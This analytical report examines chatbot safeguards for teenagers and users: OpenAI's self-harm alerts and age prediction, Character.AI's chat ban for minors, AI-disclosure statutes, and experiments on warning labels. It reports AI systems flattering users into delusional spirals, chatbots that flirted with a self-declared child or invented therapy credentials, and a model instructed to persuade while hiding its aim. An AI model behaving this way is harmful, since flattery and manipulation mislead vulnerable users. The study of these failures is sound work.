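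Next, a risk classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, has to flag the message as suggesting self-harm. ContentGrip's *OpenAI just added rules for how ChatGPT talks to teens* reports that OpenAI's classifiers work in real time. They could miss a teenager who uses unfamiliar slang, jokes about the problem or reveals it gradually over several weeks. They could also wrongly flag a song lyric, a history essay or a teenager's complaint that homework is killing them.

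Under the principles in OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT should then encourage her to find support offline and, if the danger is imminent, urge her to contact emergency services or a crisis line. It can show local helplines through a partner called ThroughLine. The model may leave out this advice, or she may ignore it. A student who only wanted to discuss a sad novel may find the advice irritating, but that is a minor drawback. Of the safeguards, this reply depends least on the others, since it doesn't require a linked parent and adults in crisis need helplines too.

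OpenAI can alert a parent who has linked their account to their child's if the child's messages raise a self-harm concern. According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, when the software flags a message, a small team of trained reviewers judges whether there are signs of acute distress. If they find them, OpenAI notifies the parent by text message, email or push notification. The notification warns of a serious self-harm concern and links to crisis resources, but the parent can't read the conversation.

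Reviewers can misjudge what they see, and any delay matters in an emergency. There may also be no parent to alert, because a teenager has to accept the link to a parent's account and can cancel it at any time, although OpenAI then tells the parent. OpenAI also removes the link when it identifies the account holder as an adult, so mistaking a teenager for an adult could switch off the alerts.

Even an accurate alert can go to a parent who is the source of the danger. When OpenAI introduced the alerts, Tech Edition (2025) pointed out that the company had not explained what it would do in that case. OpenAI said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was still working out when to involve emergency services, for example if it detected an imminent threat to life and couldn't reach a parent.

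### Why alerts about rare crises are often wrong

OpenAI acknowledges that some alerts will be false but argues that alerting a parent is better than staying silent. Because crises are rare, false alarms are a problem here, as they are when sensitive chats are routed to another model, but these false alarms can reach a teenager's parents.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose parents have linked 1 million teenagers' accounts, and in a given week 500 of those teenagers, or 0.05%, are in an acute crisis that shows in their chats. The classifier flags 90% of these accounts (its sensitivity) and 1% of all the others (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 450 teenagers in crisis and 9,995 who are not. The share of flags that are correct is

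450 ÷ (450 + 9,995) = 4.3%.

The classifier classifies about 99% of accounts correctly, yet about 96% of its flags are wrong, because teenagers who are not in crisis outnumber those who are by about 2,000 to one.

Human review greatly reduces the number of false alerts. Suppose reviewers approve alerts for 90% of the flagged teenagers who are in crisis and 5% of those who are not. Parents would then receive 405 correct alerts and about 500 false ones. OpenAI could reduce the false alerts further by making the classifier stricter. The table shows a case in which this lowers the false-positive rate to 0.1% but also lowers sensitivity to 70%, with the same reviewer approval rates.

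| Result for 1 million accounts in one week | Original classifier | Stricter classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers in crisis whom the classifier flags | 450 | 350 |
| False flags | 9,995 | about 1,000 |
| Correct alerts after review | 405 | 315 |
| False alerts after review | about 500 | about 50 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 45% | 86% |
| Teenagers in crisis whose parents get no alert | 95 | 185 |

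The stricter classifier cuts false alerts by 90% but misses almost twice as many teenagers in crisis. Which classifier is better depends on how false alerts affect families. A false alert might start an awkward but useful conversation, since a teenager who isn't in acute danger may still be unhappy. But she might also learn to hide her feelings from both the chatbot and her parents.

In July 2026, OpenAI began alerting parents when it bans a linked teenager's account over violent activity. OpenAI intends these alerts to be narrow and to exclude fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger. This is sensible because harmless talk of violence is very common among teenagers, so even a low false-positive rate would produce many false alerts.

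### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI tried milder measures before it excluded minors from its main product. In October 2024, the family of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI. The company introduced changes the same day that were meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It later promised parental controls, stronger filters and a separate model for minors, but not age verification, Futurism noted. Character.AI's guidelines, quoted by ConductAtlas, describe an under-18 model with stricter classifiers and a narrower choice of characters.

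These measures had gaps. In October 2025, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a Character.AI chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company later took down several of the bots the Bureau had flagged.

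On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. They could keep their accounts and use the characters to make videos, stories and streams. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists only these non-chat features as available to teenagers from 25 November.

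SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Character.AI would lose about 10% of its 20 million users by restricting chats for under-18s. That share is based on the ages users gave, according to aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, so the real number of minors was probably higher.

The company's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This concern is more fundamental than a faulty filter, because it means the relationship itself could be harmful even if no single message is. In an interview with Mashable reposted by ccstartup, chief executive Karandeep Anand denied that the ban was a response to specific safety concerns and called it "the right thing to do". But the decision was hardly a purely voluntary one, because several families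 were suing and regulators were asking questions.

To enforce the ban, Character.AI built a model that estimates a user's age from the characters they choose to talk to and from other site and third-party data. The company planned to apply it to new and existing users, according to TechYes' *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. Adults wrongly classified as minors could prove their age through Persona.

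Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, called the age verification plan "meaningless" unless the company explained how it would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). A guide from Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, described the ban as still in preparation and warned that users entered their own date of birth and could easily fake it. Futurism found the plans for the replacement product "a little hazy".

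Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a good first step. But she argued that Character.AI had not changed the design features that make people dependent, which also affect adults, and had not considered what suddenly losing access might do to teenagers who were already attached. Matthew Bergman, another of the families' lawyers, said that in 30 years of litigation he had not seen a company take responsibility like this.

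### How OpenAI built its teen mode

OpenAI continued to let teenagers use ChatGPT but restricted what it would do for them. Parental controls introduced on 29 September 2025 let a parent set quiet hours, turn off voice, memory or image generation, and keep a teenager's chats out of model training. Linking accounts also turned on stricter content limits. These protections applied only if a parent knew about the controls and the teenager accepted the invitation to link accounts, so they probably did little for teenagers whose parents were not involved.

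OpenAI had begun rolling out age prediction by December 2025 and described it in more detail on 20 January 2026. The system was meant to apply the content limits without a parent's help, and also to let OpenAI loosen its rules for everyone it took to be an adult. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) reported that the company was preparing to allow adult content. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's own advisory council on well-being voted unanimously against the plan. The company postponed it indefinitely but said it was still coming. Under the plan, any teenager the system mistook for an adult could have reached erotic content, so the same error rate would have done more harm.

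In July 2026, OpenAI added more frequent break reminders for teenagers. ChatGPT for Teens followed on 18 August. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) and OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a help page, list these main features:

- Study mode, which guides students with questions and hints instead of giving answers, and Study Hours, when new chats start in that mode
- quizzes, visual explanations and reminders to use Study mode when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut with homework
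- reminders to take breaks and reminders that ChatGPT is an AI tool
- a warning before some image uploads, in case the picture contains something private
- filters for graphic violence, risky viral challenges, extreme beauty ideals, and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay
- an introduction for new teenage users and a choice of colours and voices.

OpenAI also shows no advertising in these accounts. Teenagers cannot turn off the content filters, but a linked parent may be able to. At the launch, the company announced alerts about eating disorders. Its help page on parental controls still mentions only self-harm and bans over violence, so it is unclear how widely the new alerts are available.

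The mode also comes with stricter rules for the model's behaviour, which OpenAI publishes in the under-18 section of its Model Spec. With a user under 18, the model should not:

- use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence
- suggest that it has feelings for the user or claim to be conscious
- imply that it has a body or is physically present
- take part in first-person sexual or violent roleplay, even if nothing in it is graphic or explicit.

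According to ContentGrip, the ban on romantic and sexual roleplay applies even when the user presents the request as fictional, historical or educational. The rules cover attachment as well as content, so they address part of the concern that led Character.AI to end open-ended chat. But they are harder to enforce than a ban on open-ended chat, because the model has to follow them in every reply. OpenAI describes its under-18 principles as intended behaviour.

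The protections end when OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older. It removes the parental link, stops the alerts and notifies the parent and the user. Adults can opt to name a "trusted contact", whom OpenAI may notify about a serious concern involving suicide. A teenager who is struggling when she turns 18 could therefore lose a safeguard.

### Restrictions at other companies

In April 2025, Meta also began blocking Instagram accounts registered to minors from AI Studio, where users create and share chatbot characters, according to 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio*. That same morning, the outlet had published an investigation into "therapy" characters that invented licence numbers and credentials. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Meta was reacting to press coverage. Adults could still use AI Studio, and teenagers who had signed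 up with an adult's birth date presumably could too.

Reuters later obtained internal guidelines that allowed Meta's chatbot to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta called the examples inaccurate and said it had removed them. In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to block some or all of its AI characters and see summaries of the topics their children discussed with AI. Nolan reports that Meta planned to introduce these controls in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia early in 2026. Topic summaries would give parents more information than OpenAI's occasional alerts, but teenagers would have less privacy.

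Less is documented about other developers. Google lets children under 13 use Gemini through accounts that a parent supervises. Figueira and colleagues found no such accounts at the other four companies they tested. Anthropic was planning to predict which of its users were underage, according to Briefly's *OpenAI and Anthropic will start predicting when users are underage*.

### Privacy, displacement and lost support

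Age prediction is less intrusive than demanding an identity document from everyone, but it requires analysing how everyone uses the product. An adult who objects can avoid further predictions by verifying their age with Persona, if OpenAI offers that option on their account, but they then have to submit a selfie or identity document. OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or document and that Persona deletes them within seven days. These practices reduce the damage a data breach could do, though users still have to trust both companies to follow them.

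Teenagers also have an interest in keeping some conversations from their parents, so OpenAI's decision to send alerts without transcripts is a reasonable compromise. But even a short alert could make things worse for a teenager who is afraid of a parent. A service could ask teenagers in advance to name another trusted adult, but ChatGPT lets them link to only one parent or guardian at a time.

Restrictions can also drive users to products with weaker safeguards. RoboRhythms' *Character AI Age Verification When the Selfie Locks You Out*, an online guide, describes people who moved to other platforms because Character.AI's age check had wrongly locked them out. This is weak evidence and mostly concerns adults, but teenagers have the same reason to leave and many other apps available. Users are probably more likely to leave over a ban than over a teen mode that still offers most of what they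 came for. The risk that they will leave is also a reason to apply age rules to every company.

The possible loss of support is harder to judge. The Youth AI Safety Institute, which is critical of companion chatbots for minors, mentions at least two studies suggesting that they can help with loneliness, but cautions against treating this as established. An isolated teenager might lose the one place where she talks about her feelings, or she might have more reason to talk to other people, and nobody can tell in advance which will happen.

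OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues against keeping teenagers off AI, comparing it to keeping an earlier generation off the internet. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity in a given week. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth well-being, similarly argues in Semafor's *AI companies move to protect teens* (2026) that "AI is not social media" because teenagers mainly use it for schoolwork. OpenAI's figure is a good reason not to ban teenagers from general assistants, but it doesn't show how many of them also use ChatGPT for companionship.

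A ban on open-ended chat is therefore easier to justify for Character.AI than for ChatGPT. Character.AI mainly offered relationships with characters, and minors lost little help with schoolwork when it ended open-ended chat for them. For a general assistant, it makes more sense to restrict romance and emotional dependence while keeping other uses. Neither approach requires cutting off attached teenagers abruptly. Character.AI gave them less than four weeks. A longer phase-out with an offer of human support would have answered part of Jain's objection while keeping the ban.

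## How users are warned, and whether warnings help

A warning does not change the chatbot and depends on the user to act on it. Warnings cost companies very little, which may be why legislatures have required them so quickly. Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and all twelve make companies tell users that they are talking to an AI system (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). But most people who use a chatbot already know this, and in experiments some warnings have had a large effect while others have had none.

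### Four kinds of warning

An AI notice tells users that they are talking to software, not a person. ChatGPT, for example, reminds teenagers that it is an AI tool. ChatGPT also shows break reminders, which suggest that the user stop for a while. A break reminder might help someone who has been chatting all night, even if she already knows that she is talking to software.

Some warnings describe a specific way the product can go wrong. The most familiar is "ChatGPT can make mistakes". A blog post from the Uehiro Oxford Institute raises the question of whether this is enough to protect people from treating the software as if it were human. This warning is also poor at alerting users to sycophancy, because a user could reasonably take it as advice to check dates and sums and never suspect that the chatbot will take her side in a quarrel whatever she has done.

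Companies also make public announcements after an incident. OpenAI's two posts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o contained far more information than a banner could, but users saw it only if they read the posts or the news coverage. People whose false beliefs the flattering model had encouraged that weekend needed the information most, and they may have had little reason to look for it.

### What the statutes require

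Most of the legal rules concern AI notices. They differ in who must receive one and how often.

| Law and user | First notice | Repeat notices | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, all users | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day | Every three hours | November 2025 |
| California, users in general | Only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human | None | January 2026 |
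| California, users known to be minors | Yes | Every three hours, with a reminder to take a break | January 2026 |
| Washington, adults | At the start of an interaction | Every three hours | January 2027 |
| Washington, minors | At the start of an interaction | Every hour | January 2027 |

New York's *Section 1702 Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires the operator to state, in speech or writing, that the user is not communicating with a human.

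A draft of California's companion chatbot law required notices telling every user, at the start and every three hours, that the chatbot is not human, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly. The final text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, keeps the three-hourly notice only for users the operator knows are minors. Adults get a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think the chatbot was human. The law doesn't explain how to apply that test, so the law firm Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law* (2025) suggests that companies may want to give the notice anyway. Platforms must also disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

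The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) applies the hourly rule if the operator knows that the user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed at minors. It also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human. According to Tobey and colleagues, several other states' companion chatbot laws impose this second requirement only for minors.

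The Washington text requires a notice every three hours of "continued" interaction for adults and every hour of "continuous" interaction for minors, but defines neither term. If a 20-minute pause restarts the clock, a person who takes such breaks could talk to a companion chatbot all day and see only the notice at the start of each session. The rules for minors also depend on the company knowing who is a minor. A 15-year-old whom an age prediction system mistakes for an adult would get a notice only every three hours in Washington and might get none in California.

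The laws also cover different products. Washington's covers any system that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship across several interactions, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. A general assistant that remembers its users could easily fall within that definition. New York's covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, for instance by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings, according to JD Supra's *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. Oregon's law, which takes effect on the same day as Washington's, is narrower than Washington's and California's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader definitions, covering any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for business and other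 narrow uses.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires companies to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system. It does not prescribe what the notice should look like.

### What a perfectly informed user would do

No statute in the table requires a warning about sycophancy. Chandra and colleagues studied the best case for such a warning, in which a user understands it completely and never forgets it. They did this by extending their simulation of a user who reasons by Bayes' rule.

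The simulated user is unsure about a yes-or-no claim, such as whether vaccines are dangerous, which in the simulation they are not. In each round, she voices an opinion with a probability equal to her confidence in it, so if she is 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60% chance she says so. The bot then draws two data points, like the day's headlines. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points towards the falsehood. When the bot replies impartially, it passes on one of them at random. When it replies sycophantically, it picks or invents whatever suits her opinion.

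The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. For each share, they ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted the users who reached 99% confidence in the falsehood.

A naive user assumes that every reply is impartial. She knows that an alarming headline has a 3/5 chance of appearing if vaccines are dangerous and a 2/5 chance if they are safe. Each alarming reply therefore multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by

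(3/5) ÷ (2/5) = 1.5.

A reassuring reply divides the odds by 1.5, so her confidence depends only on how many more alarming replies than reassuring ones she has received. If that number is *n*, her odds are 1.5 to the power *n*.

| Net alarming replies | Odds that vaccines are dangerous | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 83.5% |
| 8 | 25.6 to 1 | 96.2% |
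| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

If alarming replies outnumber reassuring ones by 12, she goes from complete uncertainty to being more than 99% sure her fear is true. With an impartial bot this almost never happens, because 60% of the replies are reassuring. The chance of alarming replies ever getting 12 ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. With a sycophantic bot, an early run of alarming replies makes her more likely to voice the fear, which brings more alarming replies.

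Stopping a chatbot from inventing evidence helps, but it can still flatter users by choosing among true facts. In one example, a bot shows a user one of the day's two headlines about vaccines, each of which has a 40% chance of being alarming. An impartial bot would show her an alarming headline 40% of the time. If she says that vaccines are dangerous, a bot that always flatters can show her an alarming headline unless both are reassuring, which works out to 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. If she says that vaccines are safe, it shows her an alarming headline only when both are alarming, or (2/5)² = 16% of the time. If her chance of saying that vaccines are dangerous equals her confidence that they are, then once she is more than about 71% sure of this falsehood, the flattering bot's next reply is more likely to strengthen her belief than to weaken it.

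An informed user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies, but not what share of them are sycophantic. She starts by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely, and estimates it along with whether vaccines are safe. She gives less weight to agreement because it could be flattery. Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous and the first reply agrees. On her initial assumptions, the chance of this reply is 80% if vaccines are dangerous and 70% if they are safe. Her odds that vaccines are dangerous rise by a factor of only 0.8 ÷ 0.7 = 1.14, so her confidence goes from 50% to 53%, compared with 60% for a naive user. She gives full weight to a reply that contradicts her, because a sycophantic reply would always agree.

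Informed users spiralled much less often than naive ones at every level of sycophancy. But when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still spiralled significantly more often than users of an impartial bot. From about 60% upwards, the rate fell because users could detect such frequent flattery, so they ignored the bot and stayed unsure. Sycophantic bots that said only true things were harder to detect and misled informed users more effectively than bots that invented evidence. With these truthful bots, informed users spiralled significantly more often than users of an impartial bot whenever at least 20% of replies were sycophantic.

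Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 measurements by Fanous and colleagues that put sycophancy at 50% to 70% across several leading models. If a developer partly fixed this by reducing a rate of 70% to 40%, naive users would be safer, but informed users might find the remaining flattery harder to notice.

The remaining danger to informed users is small in absolute terms. By Bayes' rule, an informed user has at most about a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the falsehood, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy the user considered possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a very small rate would affect many people when a product has a billion users. Together, these points make a reasonable case for informing users, as long as nobody expects that to eliminate the danger.

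The model leaves out most of what makes real cases serious. Its user does not lose sleep, become ill, grow attached to the bot or withdraw from her friends. She considers one claim, has no source of evidence except the bot and can't leave before the conversation ends. The researchers chose the starting belief and the 2/5 and 3/5 likelihoods arbitrarily, although they say the pattern of results does not depend strongly on these values. They regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist, but that claim is too strong because a real person can ask a doctor or a relative.

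A real person may also recognise sycophancy and continue to spiral. Chandra and colleagues cite the chat transcripts of Allan Brooks and of Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. Both men began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them but continued to spiral. In other studies the researchers cite, some people who noticed sycophancy became sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it.

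### Experiments with people

The evidence consistently shows that plain AI notices make almost no difference to how much a chatbot influences people. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested one on 1,500 British adults in the last week of July 2026. Each person talked for two to six turns with GPT-5.6 Terra, which the researchers had instructed to win support for a policy without revealing that aim. On a 100-point scale, people who saw no notice moved 12.6 points towards the policy, while those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat moved 13.1 points. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

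The label probably made no significant difference because it told people nothing new. Even without a label, at least 98% of people knew that they had been talking to a chatbot. Those who saw the label had not overlooked it, since almost 98% of them remembered it afterwards. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the same result for written messages. In its experiment, 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy. The messages shifted opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average, and it made no significant difference whether the label named an AI model, a human expert or nobody.

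In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, a third group saw the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points, about half as far. They also argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative.

A more general warning can have a similar effect. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Some participants first read a short text explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate, and that people can prompt them to persuade or to present one side of an issue. Everyone then discussed housing or another political topic with a chatbot (GPT-4.1 in the first experiment, Grok 4.5 in the second). The chatbot usually argued against the participant's view.

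The warning reduced the shift in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval: 37% to 60%), or about two points on a 100-point scale. In the second experiment, also telling some people which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference. Participants' general trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warning seems to have made them wary of persuasion without putting them off AI altogether.

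These chatbots were trying to change people's minds, whereas a sycophantic one tells people that they were right all along. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, provide the most direct test of warnings about sycophancy. They recruited people who had been in a real dispute, such as one about excluding somebody, and 2,610 of them ended up in the analysis. Each discussed the dispute for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. People saw one of four things above the chat:

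- no banner
- an AI notice: "This chatbot is AI, not human"
- a sycophancy warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong"
- the sycophancy warning with an added statement about harm to relationships and well-being.

The researchers reported effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. The AI notice had no detectable effect on anything they measured. The two sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, with effects of 0.11 to 0.18. But the warnings did not reliably make people less sure they had been in the right (0.08 and 0.09) or more willing to apologise or make amends (0.06 and −0.01).

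The title's claim that warnings do not shift the chatbot's influence is slightly too strong. Before the experiment, the researchers set 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter, but the confidence intervals for both sycophancy warnings included a reduction of about 0.2 in people's belief that they were right. Everyone also talked to the same flattering model, so the results can't show what fraction of the flattery's influence a warning removed. If flattery had only a modest effect in such a short chat, a warning could have removed a good part of it without the experiment detecting the change.

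Even so, the contrast with the persuasion experiments is probably real. A warning gives someone a reason to resist a chatbot that argues against her. When the chatbot agrees with her, she can distrust it and still keep her opinion, because she already held it. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that flattery may work through feelings. In their experiment, people who read the warnings felt as understood and cared for as those who didn't.

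Real people seem to differ from Chandra's informed user, who automatically gives the bot's agreement less weight when she lowers her estimate of its reliability. Ibrahim's participants also lowered their opinion of the chatbot, but there is little sign that they then reconsidered the quarrel.

None of these experiments tested break reminders. All of them used a single conversation, so they can't show how a warning affects someone in the third week of a delusional spiral. The drop in people's wish to return could be more useful than it looks if it leads them to use the chatbot less over several weeks, but the researchers measured only what people said they would do.

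### Whether reminders can harm lonely users

Repeated AI notices might also do harm, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in a paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, which UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* summarises. They say people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Legislators, by contrast, expect people to become less attached if they remember that the chatbot isn't human. The Washington legislature, for example, names the blurring of human and artificial interaction as a cause of emotional dependency.

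*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, supports that part of the argument. It found that some people attached emotional significance to their conversations with AI even though they knew it was artificial.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that people confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge or tease them, and that confiding makes them feel closer to it. Reminding them that it isn't human could therefore strengthen the attachment. It could also upset someone who feels supported only by the chatbot. The researchers fear that in extreme cases this distress could contribute to suicidal thoughts.

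Their paper is an opinion piece with no new experiment, and the evidence for these harms is thin. The claim that reminders could cause suicidal thoughts rests partly on what one young person wrote before dying by suicide, which can't establish that effect. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, the AI notice did not make people feel less understood, although few of them can have had a long relationship with the study's chatbot. The researchers also cite earlier work by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, which found that an AI label did make people feel less heard. Nobody has yet settled the question by randomly assigning reminders to lonely people who use a companion chatbot every day.

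People disagree about when chatbots should show reminders. A 2025 opinion article in Undark argues that they should do so frequently during emotionally sensitive conversations, and should also state their limits. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders are most likely to hurt in those conversations, and want researchers to find out when to pause them. The fixed intervals in New York and Washington apply whatever the subject, so a three-hourly notice could arrive while someone is asking for help with a spreadsheet or describing a bereavement.

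Companies could reduce the risk by having the notice suggest a friend or a helpline as well as say that the chatbot is software, so that the user has somewhere else to turn. As written, the New York and Washington laws would allow this, since they set out what the notice must convey and don't forbid a company from adding to it.

### Whether to make warnings compulsory

One argument for requiring warnings is that developers can add a banner without retraining the model, and people who find it useless can ignore it. Warnings also support informed choice, because an adult can't decide how far to trust a product if its maker doesn't disclose a known fault. And some people are confused about what they are talking to, even if they were too rare in these experiments to affect the averages.

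Companies also have a reason to avoid the more informative warnings. The sycophancy warnings made people less keen to return, so a company that displayed one voluntarily could lose customers to a competitor that didn't. A legal requirement would apply to both. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of a chatbot's purpose should be binding and open to audit, because a company could write a misleading one.

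One objection is habituation, the tendency to stop noticing a message after seeing it many times. Under Washington's rules, an adult who talks to a companion chatbot for five unbroken hours a day would get about 60 notices in 30 days, and a minor would get about 150, all with much the same content. Both would probably have stopped reading them by the end of the month.

Direct evidence that people stop noticing chatbot warnings after repeated exposure is weak. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 ratings of short advisory texts from 52 people and found that the position of a disclaimer did not significantly affect how much they felt it influenced them. Todkar takes some of the results as a sign that people overlook familiar banners. But people who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as those who had seen one, so the ratings are hard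 to interpret. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the effect of their disclosure might weaken with repetition. Companies could vary the wording or show a warning only when a conversation seems to be going wrong, though the second option requires a reliable way to detect such conversations.

A second objection is that warnings shift blame to users. If a chatbot spends weeks confirming a user's delusion under a banner saying that it may flatter her, the company can say it warned her. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that warnings may offer a "false sense of protection", and legislators could also be falsely reassured if they take a banner as proof that they have dealt with the problem. Chandra's results count against blaming users, because even an ideal reasoner who knows about sycophancy can spiral into delusion.

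A law can require companies to warn users without excusing them from other duties. Washington's law, for instance, has no provision that protects a company from other claims once it has given the notice. Failure to warn is also a legal claim in its own right, so a missing warning can help a claimant. The political risk is harder to answer. Legislatures have limited time, and they may pass notice requirements instead of rules about how models behave because notice requirements are much easier to pass.

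The third objection is specific to American law, where the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies say things as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in advertising if the requirement was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), it ruled against notices that California had required from pregnancy centres, partly because the state had offered only a hypothetical justification for one of the notices.

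A notice that a chatbot is AI is plainly factual, but a company might cite the experiments to argue that repeating the notice prevents no deception when nearly all of its users already know they are talking to software. California's rule for adults is easier to defend on this point than New York's or Washington's, because it applies only where a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human.

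Warnings about sycophancy would be easier to challenge. A company could dispute the scientific claim that flattery harms people's relationships, especially if its own model flattered less than the one in the study. California's statement about suitability for minors is also partly a judgement. A state could reduce the problem by requiring companies to disclose a narrower fact that they can check, such as how often their current model agreed with false statements in a specified test.

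The notice that is easiest to defend in court has so far shown no measurable benefit for people who already know they are talking to software. Washington's separate rule against chatbots claiming to be human is better justified because it prevents a false statement that could deceive anyone, including users who have stopped reading the notice.

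## How incidents are reported, and the case for making it compulsory

An incident report is an account of a fault that has already affected users, given to a regulator, a database or the public. Most of what outsiders know about harm from chatbots comes from developers who chose to publish it, or from journalists. In the United States, a company that learns that a user was admitted to hospital after a delusional spiral can usually keep this private. In the European Union, it may have to tell the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on the most capable models, but the public might never hear about it.

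### Four forms of disclosure

| Form | What an outsider can check | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Post-mortem, a company's account of one failure | Whether the explanation fits the model's public behaviour, and whether the company keeps the promises it makes | Whether the account is complete |
| Aggregate usage statistics | Whether the figures are consistent with each other and how they change | How the company decided who counted, and what happened to those people |
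| Report to a regulator | The regulator may be able to demand records. Everyone else can check only what it publishes | Often the whole report |
| Entry in a shared database | The news stories or documents behind the entry | The company's own data, and every case that nobody submitted |

A company can explain the cause of an incident well but report little about the harm. OpenAI's post-mortem on the April 2025 update to GPT-4o explained why the company's checks had missed the model's sycophancy, but did not estimate how many users had been harmed.

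### What companies publish voluntarily

That summer, OpenAI also acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes shown content its filters should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated how serious the content was. OpenAI said it was also working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations. These details helped outsiders see where to look for the fault, but OpenAI referred only to "some cases", so they could not tell how often the filters had failed.

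In October 2025, OpenAI published statistics on users in distress. The user numbers below are its percentages multiplied by the 800 million weekly users it had at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

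The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The number of people who showed at least one sign in a week could range from 1.2 million, if the groups overlapped as much as possible, to 2.96 million, if they did not overlap at all. Of the two suicide percentages, the share of users covers only explicit indicators of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

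OpenAI acknowledged that some of these users will have been flagged by mistake. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 would produce a figure of 0.1% even if nobody was ill, which is more than the 0.07% reported for psychosis and mania. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but outsiders can't check without knowing the detector's error rates. OpenAI also said that later measurements may not be comparable, because its definitions and methods will change. If the share fell next year, outsiders would not know whether users were doing better or OpenAI had narrowed its definition.

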